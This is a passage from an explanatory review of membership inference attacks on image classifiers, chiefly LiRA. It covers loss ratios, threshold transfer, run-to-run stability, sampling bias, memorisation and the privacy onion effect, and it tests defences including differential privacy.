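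In their paper on LiRA, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues suggest replacing the accuracy gap with the loss ratio, which is the average loss on new records divided by the average loss on training records. One of their CIFAR-10 networks had an accuracy gap of only six percentage points but a loss ratio of 71. Stronger measures against overfitting reduced the gap only slightly, to under five points, but reduced the ratio to 1.9, and LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% fell from 10.3% to 2.7%. The TPR rose with the loss ratio across the 41 configurations they tested. The relationship is not perfect, since their CIFAR-100 network had a ratio of only about 10 but leaked more than the CIFAR-10 one.

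A more precise predictor comes from Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*. They attacked image networks with ten architectures on four datasets and fitted a straight line from each candidate measure to LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. The accuracy gap explained 68% of the variation in the TPR. Their own measure explained 94%, with a typical error of 3.6 percentage points instead of 8.6. It takes two steps:

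1. Find the loss that only 0.1% of the training records exceed.
2. Count the share of new records whose loss is higher than that.

The network handles the new records above the line badly because it has not trained on them. The training set must once have held a similar share of such records, and since almost none now have a high loss, training must have lowered it. LiRA can recognise these members because their loss is low under the target and high under OUT models. According to Dodd and colleagues, the accuracy gap misses much of this because it does not capture differences in the small group of records with very high losses. The LOSS attack is good only at recognising non-members, but its success at this is a good guide to how many members a stronger attack can find. The measure requires the true training set, so it suits a model's owner rather than an outsider.

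#### Are more accurate models more exposed?

Carlini and colleagues also plotted the attack's TPR on the same networks against their test accuracy, and found a clear trend of more accurate networks being more vulnerable. If that held generally, owners would have to choose between accuracy and privacy. In their tests, larger networks also leaked more than smaller ones within both families of architectures.

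Rahmani and colleagues disagree because they found the accuracy gap to be the better predictor. Among their networks with the same test accuracy, the TPR varied by up to a hundredfold. They suspect that the earlier trend arose because the networks had trained on different records, some easier to attack than others. The disagreement is only partial, since among networks with the same gap, the more accurate ones tended to leak more.

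How a network becomes more accurate probably affects its leakage more than the accuracy itself does. Rahmani and colleagues kept one architecture and varied the training methods. Combining several kinds of augmentation raised test accuracy from 77% to 89% and cut the TPR from 19.6% to 0.18%. Carlini and colleagues also varied the size of the network, and a larger network can be both more accurate and better at memorising unusual records. Augmentation may therefore reduce leakage while improving accuracy, whereas enlarging the network may increase both.

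### What the authors left open

In their talk, Carlini and colleagues said that "everything we know about membership inference attack results may be wrong", then qualified this in a long footnote. They still thought that differentially private training prevents the attacks and that the loss helps to reveal membership. But earlier research had tested most other claims with weak attacks and average-case metrics, so they wanted others to retest them.

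The LiRA paper included an initial study of attackers who can see the target model's parameters. Adding the size of the gradient to the attack raised the AUC but did not improve results at low FPRs. The paper left open whether other kinds of access, such as to intermediate versions of the model during training, would help an attacker confidently identify members.

"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" also tested differentially private training, which limits how far any one record can move the parameters (clipping) and adds random noise to each training step. Clipping alone weakened LiRA considerably. With loose clipping, a very small amount of noise reduced the attack to chance, even though the formal privacy guarantee was then too weak to be meaningful. The noise also reduced the accuracy of the plain convolutional networks in this test. With the loosest clipping, they classified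 84.0% of new photographs correctly without noise and 73.9% with a little noise.

The LiRA paper leaves open whether defences that had failed against average-case attacks might stop a confident attacker, and whether differential privacy is a reliable defence when its guarantees are too weak to be meaningful. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) studied both questions in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*. They adapted LiRA to five defences without formal guarantees and used it to attack the most vulnerable records. None of the five protected those records well. Differentially private training, tuned for high accuracy and without a meaningful guarantee, gave better privacy than all five at similar accuracy.

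Another open question was how well attacks work when the attacker sees only the predicted label. Such attacks can match the balanced accuracy of shadow-model attacks, usually by measuring how much a record must change before its predicted label changes. *OSLO* (2024), which proposes a newer label-only attack, reports that earlier ones typically need many queries and still identify few members at low FPRs.

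## Does LiRA hold up on well-trained models with realistic attackers?

In tests by Carlini and colleagues, LiRA identified 8.4% of a CIFAR-10 network's training examples at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and 2.2% at a rate of 0.001%. The table shows the precision each result implies at different prior probabilities of membership.

| LiRA's result on CIFAR-10 | Prior of 50% | Prior of 10% | Prior of 1% | Prior of 0.1% |
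|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR 8.4% at an FPR of 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 46% | 8% |
| TPR 2.2% at an FPR of 0.001% | Over 99.9% | 99.6% | 96% | 69% |

If one tested record in a hundred is a member, the looser threshold gives more false alarms than correct identifications. The stricter threshold avoids this and still finds about a quarter as many members as the looser one. LiRA's usefulness to an attacker who searches a large population therefore depends on whether the attacker can find the right threshold, and on the result at a 0.001% false-positive rate. That result is based on two or three false positives in total.

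### Where the threshold comes from

Researchers set the thresholds in published ROC curves using records whose membership they already know. An outside attacker has no such records and, as Ye and colleagues objected, has to choose a threshold beforehand.

On a single target, this method makes results at the strictest FPRs look perfect. With 25,000 non-members, one false alarm already puts the FPR above 0.001%. The threshold must therefore lie above the highest-scoring non-member, which makes precision 100% at any prior. Jebreel and Sánchez got this result for every version of LiRA on all four of their datasets. Carlini and colleagues combined ten runs, which allows finer measurement, but they still set their thresholds using scores with known membership.

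A real attacker can set the threshold on shadow models instead. To test this, Jebreel and Sánchez trained 256 models for each dataset and training method, each on a random half of the data. They used each model as the target once, and set the threshold to the median of those that the other 255 models would have needed to reach the chosen FPR. The attacker was otherwise well equipped, with shadow models that had the target's architecture and were trained in the same way on data from the same pool.

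The thresholds varied a great deal between models. On a CIFAR-10 network, a threshold's typical distance from the median was 7.5% of the median at an FPR of 0.1%, and 27% at 0.001%. At the stricter rate, each model's threshold depends on its highest-scoring non-member, so one unusual image can change it a lot.

### What better training does to the attack

Jebreel and Sánchez compared three ways of training a network:

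- **Baseline.** This follows Carlini and colleagues. It uses mirrored and shifted copies of each photograph, Cutout (which blanks out a square of the picture), a penalty on large parameters and early stopping.
- **Anti-overfitting.** This replaces Cutout with rotation, colour changes and CutMix, which pastes a patch of one picture into another and mixes their labels. It also adds 10% dropout and doubles the penalty. For the purchase data, which has no pictures to alter, it uses 50% dropout and the doubled penalty.
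- **Transfer learning.** This starts from a network that has already trained on ImageNet and continues training it for five passes over the new data, with similar measures against overfitting.

The table gives the TPR of online LiRA at an FPR of 0.1%, with thresholds taken from the target's own scores. The attack uses either a separate variance for each record or one shared by all records. The loss ratio is again the test loss divided by the training loss.

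| Data and training | Test accuracy | Loss ratio | TPR, separate variances | TPR, shared variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, baseline | 93.6% | 71.0 | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10, anti-overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| CIFAR-10, transfer learning | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-100, baseline | 69.3% | 10.2 | 15.8% | 11.3% |
| CIFAR-100, anti-overfitting | 68.2% | 1.5 | 3.1% | 2.4% |
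| CIFAR-100, transfer learning | 83.6% | 1.8 | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| Traffic signs, baseline | 98.7% | 1.4 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Traffic signs, transfer learning | 98.9% | 1.0 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Purchases, baseline | 94.9% | 1.7 | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| Purchases, anti-overfitting | 93.2% | 1.2 | 0.8% | 0.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the better-trained networks were more accurate and much harder to attack. Jebreel and Sánchez report that the TPR fell 3.8-fold with anti-overfitting and 20-fold with transfer learning. Those figures assume that the attacker keeps using separate variances, but shared variances work better once the network no longer overfits. An attacker who switched to them would see the TPR fall threefold and twelvefold, respectively.

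The offline attack weakened more than the online one. It identified only 3.3% of members on the CIFAR-10 baseline, less than a third of the online figure, and did no better than chance after transfer learning. Carlini and colleagues had found a much smaller gap between the two attacks.

Jebreel and Sánchez conclude that an owner can get this protection without losing accuracy. That is true of CIFAR-10, but anti-overfitting lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on CIFAR-100 and almost two on the purchase data. The transfer-learning experiment tested only the new data, and the ImageNet pictures used for pretraining may leak too.

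### How precise is LiRA with borrowed thresholds?

The next table shows the CIFAR-10 results when Jebreel and Sánchez used thresholds from shadow models to aim for an FPR of 0.001%. Precision is the average over the 256 targets.

| Training | Variances | TPR | Actual FPR | Precision, 10% prior | Precision, 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Separate | 3.99% | 0.002% | 99% | 95% |
| Anti-overfitting | Separate | 0.22% | 0.033% | 91% | 67% |
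| Transfer learning | Separate | 0.08% | 0.017% | 71% | 49% |
| Baseline | Shared | 2.91% | 0.002% | 99% | 93% |
| Anti-overfitting | Shared | 0.64% | 0.002% | 97% | 80% |
| Transfer learning | Shared | 0.08% | 0.002% | 84% | 59% |

Precision varied widely between targets. With separate variances and a 1% prior, its standard deviation was 6 percentage points on the baseline, 35 with anti-overfitting and 45 with transfer learning. Much of this spread arises because the attack flags so few records. If it flags 50 of a target's 25,000 members with no false alarms, the measured precision is 100%. One false alarm raises the FPR to 0.004%, and precision at a 1% prior drops to about 34%. On the baseline, where the attack flags about 1,000 members, one false alarm lowers precision only to 91%.

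Jebreel and Sánchez mainly blame thresholds that transfer poorly between models. Their figures support this for separate variances, where the actual FPR after transfer learning was 17 times the intended one. With anti-overfitting, the FPR was 0.033% with a standard deviation of 0.466%, and one target in 256 with an FPR of about 7.5% could produce both numbers. That target would have about 1,900 false alarms, far more than all the others together, but it hardly affects an average that counts every target equally.

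With shared variances, the transferred thresholds gave an actual FPR of about 0.002% in all three cases. Precision still fell, because the attack caught fewer members while making the same number of false alarms. Better training would therefore reduce precision even for an attacker who could choose thresholds perfectly.

Targeting an FPR of 0.1% makes the thresholds more stable but lowers precision. With separate variances and a 10% prior, average precision was 92% on the baseline, 73% with anti-overfitting techniques and 37% with transfer learning. At a 1% prior, it fell to 51%, 22% and 5%.

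*Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* reports more encouraging results for attackers. It set a threshold for a 1% FPR by attacking ten simulated targets, and that threshold gave an FPR close to 1% on ten real targets. The attacks needed only eight further shadow models online and four offline. However, if 1% of candidates are members, an attack with a 1% FPR has a precision of about 50% even when it catches every member. Thresholds set on simulated targets therefore seem reliable at FPRs that are too high for finding rare members.

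These tests also matched the shadow models closely to the target. According to Jebreel and Sánchez, *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* found that thresholds transfer poorly between datasets and between architectures.

### Does the attack flag the same records every time?

An owner might run LiRA to find the most exposed people and protect or remove their records. This only works if another run would produce roughly the same list. Jebreel and Sánchez repeated their CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times with anti-overfitting measures, training 256 new models each time and changing only the random seeds. They counted a photograph as flagged in a run if LiRA detected it in at least one of the 128 models trained on it.

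At an FPR of 0.001%, two runs typically agreed on 954 of the 2,142 photographs that either of them flagged. All 12 runs agreed on 367 of the 4,833 that at least one flagged, an overlap of 7.6%. At an FPR of 0.1%, the overlap across all 12 was 15.2%. Adding runs with other architectures and training methods lowered the overlap further.

The 7.6% makes the agreement between runs look worse than it is. The Jaccard index divides the number of records in every list by the number in at least one list, so it can only fall as runs are added. The figures for pairs of runs imply that a typical run flagged about 1,550 photographs, and that almost a quarter of these were on every other run's list too. Still, an owner who relied on a single run would miss many photographs that another run would flag.

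Stricter criteria hardly improved agreement between runs. When Jebreel and Sánchez counted only photographs with no false alarms in a run, all 12 runs agreed on 90 of 4,817. Requiring detection in at least 64 of the 128 models left 401 photographs, none of which appeared in every run.

Other attacks have the same problem. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) compared the members that repeated runs of the same attack detected. According to Jebreel and Sánchez, the overlap between runs was below 0.4 at an FPR of 0.1% for six leading attacks, including LiRA. Only the LOSS attack gave consistent results, because it involves no randomness, but its false alarms make it useless for identifying individual members. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* recommends looking at all the members that any run detects, which it calls the attack's coverage, because a single run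 understates what the method can find.

LiRA's ranking of the photographs was much more stable than its lists. Jebreel and Sánchez scored each photograph by the median log likelihood ratio among models trained on it minus the median among the others. The rank correlation between runs averaged about 83% over all 50,000 photographs. The very top of the ranking still changed, with two runs sharing about 330 of their top 500 photographs and all 12 runs sharing 134. But about 90% of the photographs that dropped out of the top 1% in some run stayed within the top 6%.

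An owner can therefore protect a larger group and rely less on the exact cut-off. Taking the top 2.24% of the ranking from each run put 368 photographs in all 12 lists, nearly the same as the 367 under the strict threshold. The 12 lists together contained 2,280 photographs, compared with 4,833 under the strict threshold.

Unstable lists of flagged records matter less to an attacker, who faces one fixed model. A photograph may leave a clear trace in one network and a faint one in the next, but a correct flag still exposes the person pictured to whoever holds the first network. Jebreel and Sánchez make the same point, and criticize only conclusions about individual records drawn from a single run.

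### The loss ratio as a warning sign

The loss ratio captures differences in confidence that the accuracy gap misses. In the CIFAR-10 baseline, the average training loss of 0.0032 corresponds to a typical probability of 99.7% for the correct class, and the average test loss of 0.227 corresponds to about 80%. With anti-overfitting, the typical probability fell to 87% on training photographs but barely changed on new ones, at 78%. Members stood out less, although both networks classified almost all of them correctly.

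Across 41 combinations of data, architecture and training, the rank correlation between the loss ratio and online LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was 0.78. Some of the individual results come from a Wide ResNet that Jebreel and Sánchez trained on CIFAR-10 in many different ways:

| Training | Loss ratio | Test accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring and shifting | 714 | 93.0% | 8.5% |
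| The same, with Cutout | 26 | 93.8% | 5.9% |
| Mirroring, shifting, rotation, colour changes and CutMix | 1.6 | 93.7% | 1.9% |
| The same, with 10% dropout and a doubled penalty | 1.4 | 93.2% | 1.2% |
| Mirroring, shifting, Cutout and 50% dropout | 1.8 | 90.0% | 1.0% |
| Mirroring, shifting, Cutout and a penalty 100 times larger | 1.0 | 18.9% | 0.1% |

Adding Cutout reduced the loss ratio 27-fold but lowered the TPR by less than a third. Lowering a high ratio gives little protection, and most of the protection comes once the ratio is close to 1. The last network has a perfect ratio only because it learned almost nothing, so a model owner has to consider the ratio together with the accuracy.

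Jebreel and Sánchez suggest that networks with a ratio below 2 are much less vulnerable. This is a rough guide at best, since the baseline purchase model had a ratio of 1.7 and LiRA identified 4.5% of its members. The ratio's main advantage is that a model's owner can calculate it from losses recorded during ordinary training, without running an attack. Dodd and colleagues' measure, based on the highest losses, takes equally little computation and explained more of the variation in their own tests.

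### Sampling from a finite pool

In the security game, every training set is a fresh draw from the whole population. Real experiments have limited data, so researchers draw all their training sets from one pool, usually taking half of it each time. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that sampling this way makes membership attacks look stronger than they would be against independent training sets.

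Two random halves of a pool have about half of their records in common, so models trained on them resemble each other more than models trained on independent data. In the extreme case, a training set that used the entire pool would be the same every time, and the models would differ only through the randomness of training. If each model trains on *N* records from a pool of *N*<sub>+</sub>, sampling theory gives

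$$\text{measured variance} \approx \text{true variance} \times \left(1 - \frac{N}{N_+}\right)$$

When *N* is half the pool, the measured variance is half the true one. Narrower curves overlap less, so the IN and OUT scores look easier to separate. For a single record with bell-shaped scores, the AUC of an attack that thresholds the score is

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{v_1 + v_2}}\right)$$

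where *d* is the IN mean minus the OUT mean, *v*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>2</sub> are the variances of the IN and OUT scores, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Suppose the two means are 0.7 apart and both true variances are 1. The fraction is 0.7/√2, or about 0.50, and the AUC is 0.69. If the experiment halves both variances, the fraction becomes 0.70 and the AUC reads 0.76.

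The simplest correction divides the measured variance by 1 − *N*/*N*<sub>+</sub>. It overcorrects when some of the variance comes from sources the pool does not affect, such as the random starting parameters. Suppose the true variance is 1, of which 0.6 comes from the choice of data and 0.4 from other randomness. Using half the pool gives a measured variance of 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, and dividing by one half gives 1.4. Jälkö and colleagues therefore also propose training models at two different sampling fractions. The measured variance should change linearly with the fraction, so two measurements are enough to separate the two sources.

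They tested both corrections on 100 records each from a census table and a set of tissue images, keeping the training sets at 1,000 records and varying the size of the pool. The uncorrected AUC rose as the training sets took up more of the pool, although the true risk had not changed. On the tissue images, both corrections brought the AUC back close to its population value. On the census data, the simple correction gave values that were too low when the training sets took up a large share of the pool, and the two-point version came closer.

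The main experiments of Carlini and colleagues and of Jebreel and Sánchez both used half the pool, so the second paper's lower figures may still be somewhat too high. The size of the bias on their networks is unknown. The narrower variance would be correct for an attacker who knows the exact pool but not which half the owner used.

### One threshold, many false-positive rates

Jälkö and colleagues also examine what a published FPR means for a single person. Measuring a low FPR separately for each record would take thousands of models, so researchers usually pool the scores of all records and choose one threshold. The pooled FPR is the average of the individual records' FPRs, which can differ widely.

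Their point is easy to see with LiRA's own formula. Suppose the attacker flags every record with a log likelihood ratio above 2, and that a record's IN and OUT scores have equal variances. The outcome then depends only on the gap between the two means, measured in standard deviations:

| Gap between the IN and OUT means | FPR for this record | TPR for this record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Practically 0% | Practically 0% |
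| 1 | 0.6% | 7% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 98% |

If the four kinds of record were equally common, the published FPR would be about 0.8%. The attack would wrongly label non-members of the third kind as members at almost three times that rate.

The remedy is to subtract each record's OUT mean from its score and divide by its OUT standard deviation. Every record's OUT scores then follow the same bell curve, so a single threshold gives every record the same FPR. Offline LiRA already does this in effect. Jälkö and colleagues ran tests on census data and CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 1%, using 4,096 models to measure the true average TPR over records. The ordinary combined list overestimated that average, while the rescaled scores came close to it with as few as 64 models.

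Whether the ordinary list overstates the threat depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker searching a large dataset does best with one threshold on the likelihood ratio, because it allows false alarms where they yield the most correct identifications. The combined figure describes this attacker correctly, but it is misleading as a measure of any one person's risk or as a way to compare two defences that spread the false alarms differently.

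### Calibration and uncertainty

Carlini and colleagues' experiments show that some networks leak more than others with the same accuracy, and Zhu and colleagues offer a theory of why. They start from a general limit on how well any attack can separate two distributions. An attacker's advantage, the TPR minus the FPR, cannot exceed

$$\sqrt{D(\text{out} \,\|\, \text{in}) + D(\text{in} \,\|\, \text{out})}$$

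Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when they are identical. To calculate it, Zhu and colleagues assume that prediction vectors follow a Dirichlet distribution, a common model for lists of probabilities that add up to 1. Three quantities then determine the limit:

- **Calibration error** is the relative amount by which models that trained on the record overstate the probability of its correct class. If the true probability is 0.5 and these models give 0.6 on average, the error is 0.2.
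- **Aleatoric uncertainty** is the ambiguity of the record itself. A blurred photograph that could equally well show a cat or a dog has an uncertainty of 0.5, and more data would not change that.
- **Epistemic uncertainty** reflects how much the output varies between models with different training sets. It shrinks as the training sets grow.

The limit rises with the calibration error and falls as aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty grows. With a calibration error of 0.2, an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.5 and an epistemic uncertainty of 0.25, the limit is about 0.46 for an attacker who sees only the correct class's probability. Halving the calibration error lowers the limit to about 0.23, and doubling the epistemic uncertainty instead lowers it to about 0.37.

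This fits the other findings. Measures against overfitting lower the calibration error, mainly by reducing overconfidence on training records. Drawing all the training sets from one pool makes the models' outputs vary less, which acts like lower epistemic uncertainty and makes the attack look stronger. The theory also implies that small training sets protect their members if the calibration error stays the same. In practice the error usually rises because networks trained on little data tend to overfit, and Shokri and colleagues' attack did better on smaller training sets.

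In the simulations, the true advantage followed the limits closely, and the trends were the same at an FPR of 0.1%. But the simulated outputs were drawn from the Dirichlet distribution that the analysis assumes, so the agreement supports the mathematics more than the assumption. Zhu and colleagues checked the assumption on two image networks, each trained on 4,000 pictures, and the fitted curves matched the observed probabilities well for the one class they examined.

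### How much of the threat is left?

Jebreel and Sánchez argue that the networks LiRA attacks best are the ones least fit for sensitive uses, where owners need high accuracy and will take care to avoid overfitting. Their traffic-sign network supports this. It was nearly 99% accurate before any special measures, and LiRA had almost no success against it.

The CIFAR-10 baseline fits the argument less well. Its test accuracy was 93.6%, only half a percentage point below the anti-overfitting version, and its developers had already used several standard methods against overfitting. An owner who looked only at accuracy would have little reason to prefer the safer network on CIFAR-10, and would have chosen the leakier one on CIFAR-100 and purchases. Even with thresholds from shadow models alone, LiRA's precision on this baseline was 95% at a 1% prior. LiRA did work on the kind of network Carlini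 and colleagues attacked, but nobody knows how many deployed models resemble it.

Some risk also remains after better training. Online LiRA with shared variances still identified 0.64% of the training members of the CIFAR-10 network trained to reduce overfitting, about 160 photographs per target, with an average precision of 97% at a 10% prior. That meets the 95% standard Jebreel and colleagues proposed in their review. Transfer learning brought the attack's precision below that standard on both CIFAR datasets.

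Jebreel and Sánchez tested small and medium-sized classifiers and listed several conditions under which their results may not hold. A model with little data or very uneven classes may overfit despite the usual precautions. Members and non-members may come from different periods or places, which can make them easier to tell apart. An attacker with access to the parameters may do better.

A model's owner does not have an outside attacker's limits, because the owner knows the training set and can set the threshold on the target model itself. The owner may also want to know the worst that a better-informed attacker could do, and Jebreel and Sánchez accept LiRA as a useful upper estimate for this purpose. But the estimate is an average over records, so even when it is low, the attack may identify a few people almost every time.

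## Whose records are most exposed, and what does that mean for defences?

LiRA's TPR is an average over all of a network's members, so a TPR of 4% could mean that the attack identifies 4% of them almost every time and the others almost never. Aerni and colleagues found that in ordinary networks a small group of members faces most of the risk.

An absurd "defence" called name and shame illustrates the problem. Instead of a model, the owner publishes whether one particular person's record was in the training data, which leaves that person with no privacy and everyone else with complete privacy. If there are 25,000 members, the attacker's TPR exceeds the FPR by only 0.004 percentage points, so the defence passes the usual tests. The gap shrinks as more people are added to the dataset, which makes the defence look even better.

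To measure the risk for each photograph, Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 networks, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, so about half of the networks had trained on any given photograph. LiRA used 64 networks as shadow models and attacked the rest. With one threshold per network, set to flag 0.1% of the non-members, the average true-positive rate was about 4%. They then gave each photograph its own threshold, so that the attack wrongly flagged it in at most 0.1% of the networks that had not trained on it. For the most vulnerable photograph, the attack correctly flagged it in about 99.9% of the networks that had trained on it.

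The TPR falls quickly further down the ranking. It was 63% for the 500 most vulnerable photographs together. The most exposed photographs include pictures of people labelled "truck", a bird on a car, a boat on land and an aeroplane without wings.

### Why unusual records stand out

The LiRA paper contains an experiment on this question. The researchers added 1,000 unusual pictures to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs and trained shadow models on the enlarged set. For each added picture, they measured how far apart the IN and OUT curves were:

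$$d = \frac{|\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}}|}{\sigma_{\text{in}} + \sigma_{\text{out}}}$$

A record with an OUT mean of −1, an IN mean of 4 and standard deviations of 1 has a *d* of 2.5. If the curves are bell-shaped, an attack with an FPR of 0.1% for this record has a TPR of about 97%. A record with an OUT mean of 6, an IN mean of 7 and the same standard deviations has a *d* of 0.5 and a TPR of about 2%. If one member in a hundred had a *d* of 2.5 and the other members' IN and OUT curves were identical, the average TPR would be about 1%.

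Ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs had scores close to 0. Scores were higher on average for ImageNet pictures of the same ten kinds of object, which differ slightly in style, higher still for CIFAR-100 pictures with random CIFAR-10 labels, and highest for CIFAR-10 test photographs with random labels. A model that has not trained on a truck labelled "frog" confidently classifies it as a truck, so it gives "frog" a probability near zero. Only training on that record can raise the probability much. A CIFAR-100 picture belongs to none of the ten classes, so an OUT model does not confidently predict any of them, and training changes the label's probability less.

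Random labels are an extreme case, but real datasets also contain records that a model can get right only by training on them. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured this with a memorisation value:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained with } i] - \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained without } i]$$

The memorisation value is near 0 for a typical picture and near 1 for a picture that the network classifies correctly only after training on it. It equals the correctness rule's advantage on that record, because the two probabilities are the rule's TPR and FPR. At a memorisation value of 0.9, therefore, even an attacker who sees only the predicted class can usually tell whether the record was in the training set.

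Feldman proposed that memorisation is necessary for high accuracy because natural data has a long tail of rare cases. If a training set contains hundreds of pictures of sparrows and only one of a kiwi, a network that ignores the kiwi will misclassify kiwis later, so memorising that picture improves its accuracy. But during training the network can't tell a rare, useful picture from a wrongly labelled one, so a network that memorises the kiwi will also memorise the mistakes.

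To test this theory, Feldman and Zhang trained thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of the data. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training pictures had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random pictures lowered it by 2.6 points. On CIFAR-100, they found 1,015 pairs in which one memorised training picture greatly improved accuracy on one test picture. Removing the training pictures in these pairs lowered accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%, and almost all of the loss was on the 888 test pictures in the pairs.

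Some of this benefit is an artefact of data collection. The pairs with the strongest influence were almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken together. But more than 80% of the pairs had a weaker influence, and most of those were merely similar pictures, as the theory predicts. Feldman and Zhang conclude that limiting memorisation will reduce accuracy, most of all for under-represented groups.

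### What happens when the owner removes the exposed records?

An owner who knows which records are exposed could delete them and train again. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) tried this on CIFAR-10 in *The Privacy Onion Effect*. Using 200,000 networks, they ranked the 50,000 photographs by how often LiRA judged their membership correctly. Single runs of LiRA produce unstable lists, but this ranking was stable, as two separate halves of the networks agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed photographs. They deleted those 5,000, trained new networks on the remaining 45,000, and ran the attack again.

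| Training data | Photographs attacked | TPR at an FPR of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | All 50,000 | 1.5% |
| All 50,000 | The 45,000 less exposed | 0.1% |
| The 45,000 less exposed | The same 45,000 | 0.6% |

Deletion cut the TPR only to 0.6%, because some photographs that had been safe became exposed. If each photograph's exposure were fixed, the TPR would have fallen to 0.1%. Carlini and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion, where removing one layer uncovers the next. Deleting the photographs in 50 rounds of 100, with a new ranking each time, gave almost the same result.

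They ruled out several explanations. Deleting 5,000 random photographs had almost no effect on the attack, so the smaller training set was not the cause. The originally deleted photographs had not been using up the network's capacity to memorise either, because replacing them with 5,000 randomly labelled CIFAR-100 pictures did not protect the other photographs. The effect also persisted after they removed 5,275 near-duplicates from the dataset.

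The best explanation is that similar records make one another harder to detect. Carlini and colleagues took the ten photographs without duplicates whose exposure had risen most. Deleting all 5,000 had raised the attack's average advantage on these ten from 0.42 to 0.80. Deleting only 25 well-chosen photographs for each of the ten produced more than half of that increase. The same procedure raised the advantage on ten random photographs only from 0.34 to 0.42. If a training set has two photographs of kiwis, a network can learn something about kiwis from either one, and deleting one leaves the other as the only example.

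An audit therefore applies only to the dataset that the owner tested. If people with unusual records use a legal right to have them deleted, others with similar records may become easier to identify. An attacker could exploit this by contributing records similar to the victim's and then asking the owner to delete them. Carlini and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test the attack on a deployed model.

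### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits the influence of every record, whether or not anyone knows that the record is unusual. It is a property of a training algorithm *M* that involves some randomness. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ by one record, and any set *S* of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

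Adding one record can thus multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e<sup>ε</sup>, apart from a small allowance δ. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection.

The limit on membership inference follows in three steps:

1. Let *D′* be a training set without Maya's record, and let *D* be the same set with her record added.
2. Choose any attack, and let *S* be the set of all models for which it answers "member" about Maya.
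3. The probability that *M*(*D*) is in *S* is then the attack's TPR for Maya's record, and the probability that *M*(*D′*) is in *S* is its FPR.

Substituting these into the definition gives

$$\text{TPR} \leq e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{FPR} + \delta$$

Under differential privacy with an ε of 1 and a δ of 0.00001, an attack with an FPR of 0.1% can have a TPR of at most 2.718 × 0.001 + 0.00001, or about 0.27%. An attacker who was 10% sure that a given person was a member can be at most 23% sure after a positive result. An attack on name and shame has a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 0, so that mechanism would need a δ of 1.

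The two rates in this formula describe one record over many possible training runs, and the bound holds for every record and every dataset, which an average over a population does not guarantee. The bound is useful only when ε is small. At an FPR of 0.1%, it exceeds 100% once ε is above about 6.9, so it no longer limits the attack.

### Testing defences on the worst cases

Aerni and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to re-test five defences that offer no formal guarantee. Measuring an attack on a single record at a false-positive rate of 0.1% takes thousands of networks, so they planted 500 records, called canaries, meant to be as exposed as the worst natural one. For each defence they trained 64 networks, each on a random half of the canaries and all of the other 49,500 photographs. One guess per canary per network gave 32,000 guesses for each defence, enough to measure the false-positive rate.

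The table compares standard LiRA's TPR on ordinary photographs with the TPR of adapted attacks on canaries, where both the attack and the canaries are adapted to each defence. Both TPRs are at an FPR of 0.1%.

| Defence | How it works | Test accuracy | TPR, ordinary | TPR, canaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100% |
| SELENA | Trains on the predictions of models that have not seen the record | 93.1% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
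| DFKD | Trains on synthetic pictures made with the help of a first model | 92.4% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| RelaxLoss | Keeps the training loss above a set level | 88.9% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| Self-supervised (MoCo) | Learns features from pictures without labels | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| Self-supervised (SimCLR) | The same, with a different method | 88.2% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| HAMP | Trains for low confidence and randomises the probabilities | 88.3% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
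| Private training, 88% target | Clips each record's influence and adds noise | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Private training, 91% target | The same, tuned for accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| Private training, 92% target | The same, tuned further | 91.9% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

The average can be misleading. DFKD, for example, looked like the most private of the five defences on ordinary photographs but was the second worst on canaries. Its final model never trains on a real picture, yet it still learns wrong labels that the first model memorised.

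The researchers tested each defence differently. HAMP, like some of the defences that Shokri and colleagues tried, hides the probabilities but keeps the predicted class, so the attack queried 18 altered copies of each photograph and checked which ones the model classified correctly. Self-supervised learning does not use labels to learn features, so mislabelled images would not have worked as canaries, and the researchers used ImageNet pictures instead. They also gave the attacker direct access to the part of the network that had learned the features, which an outside attacker may not have.

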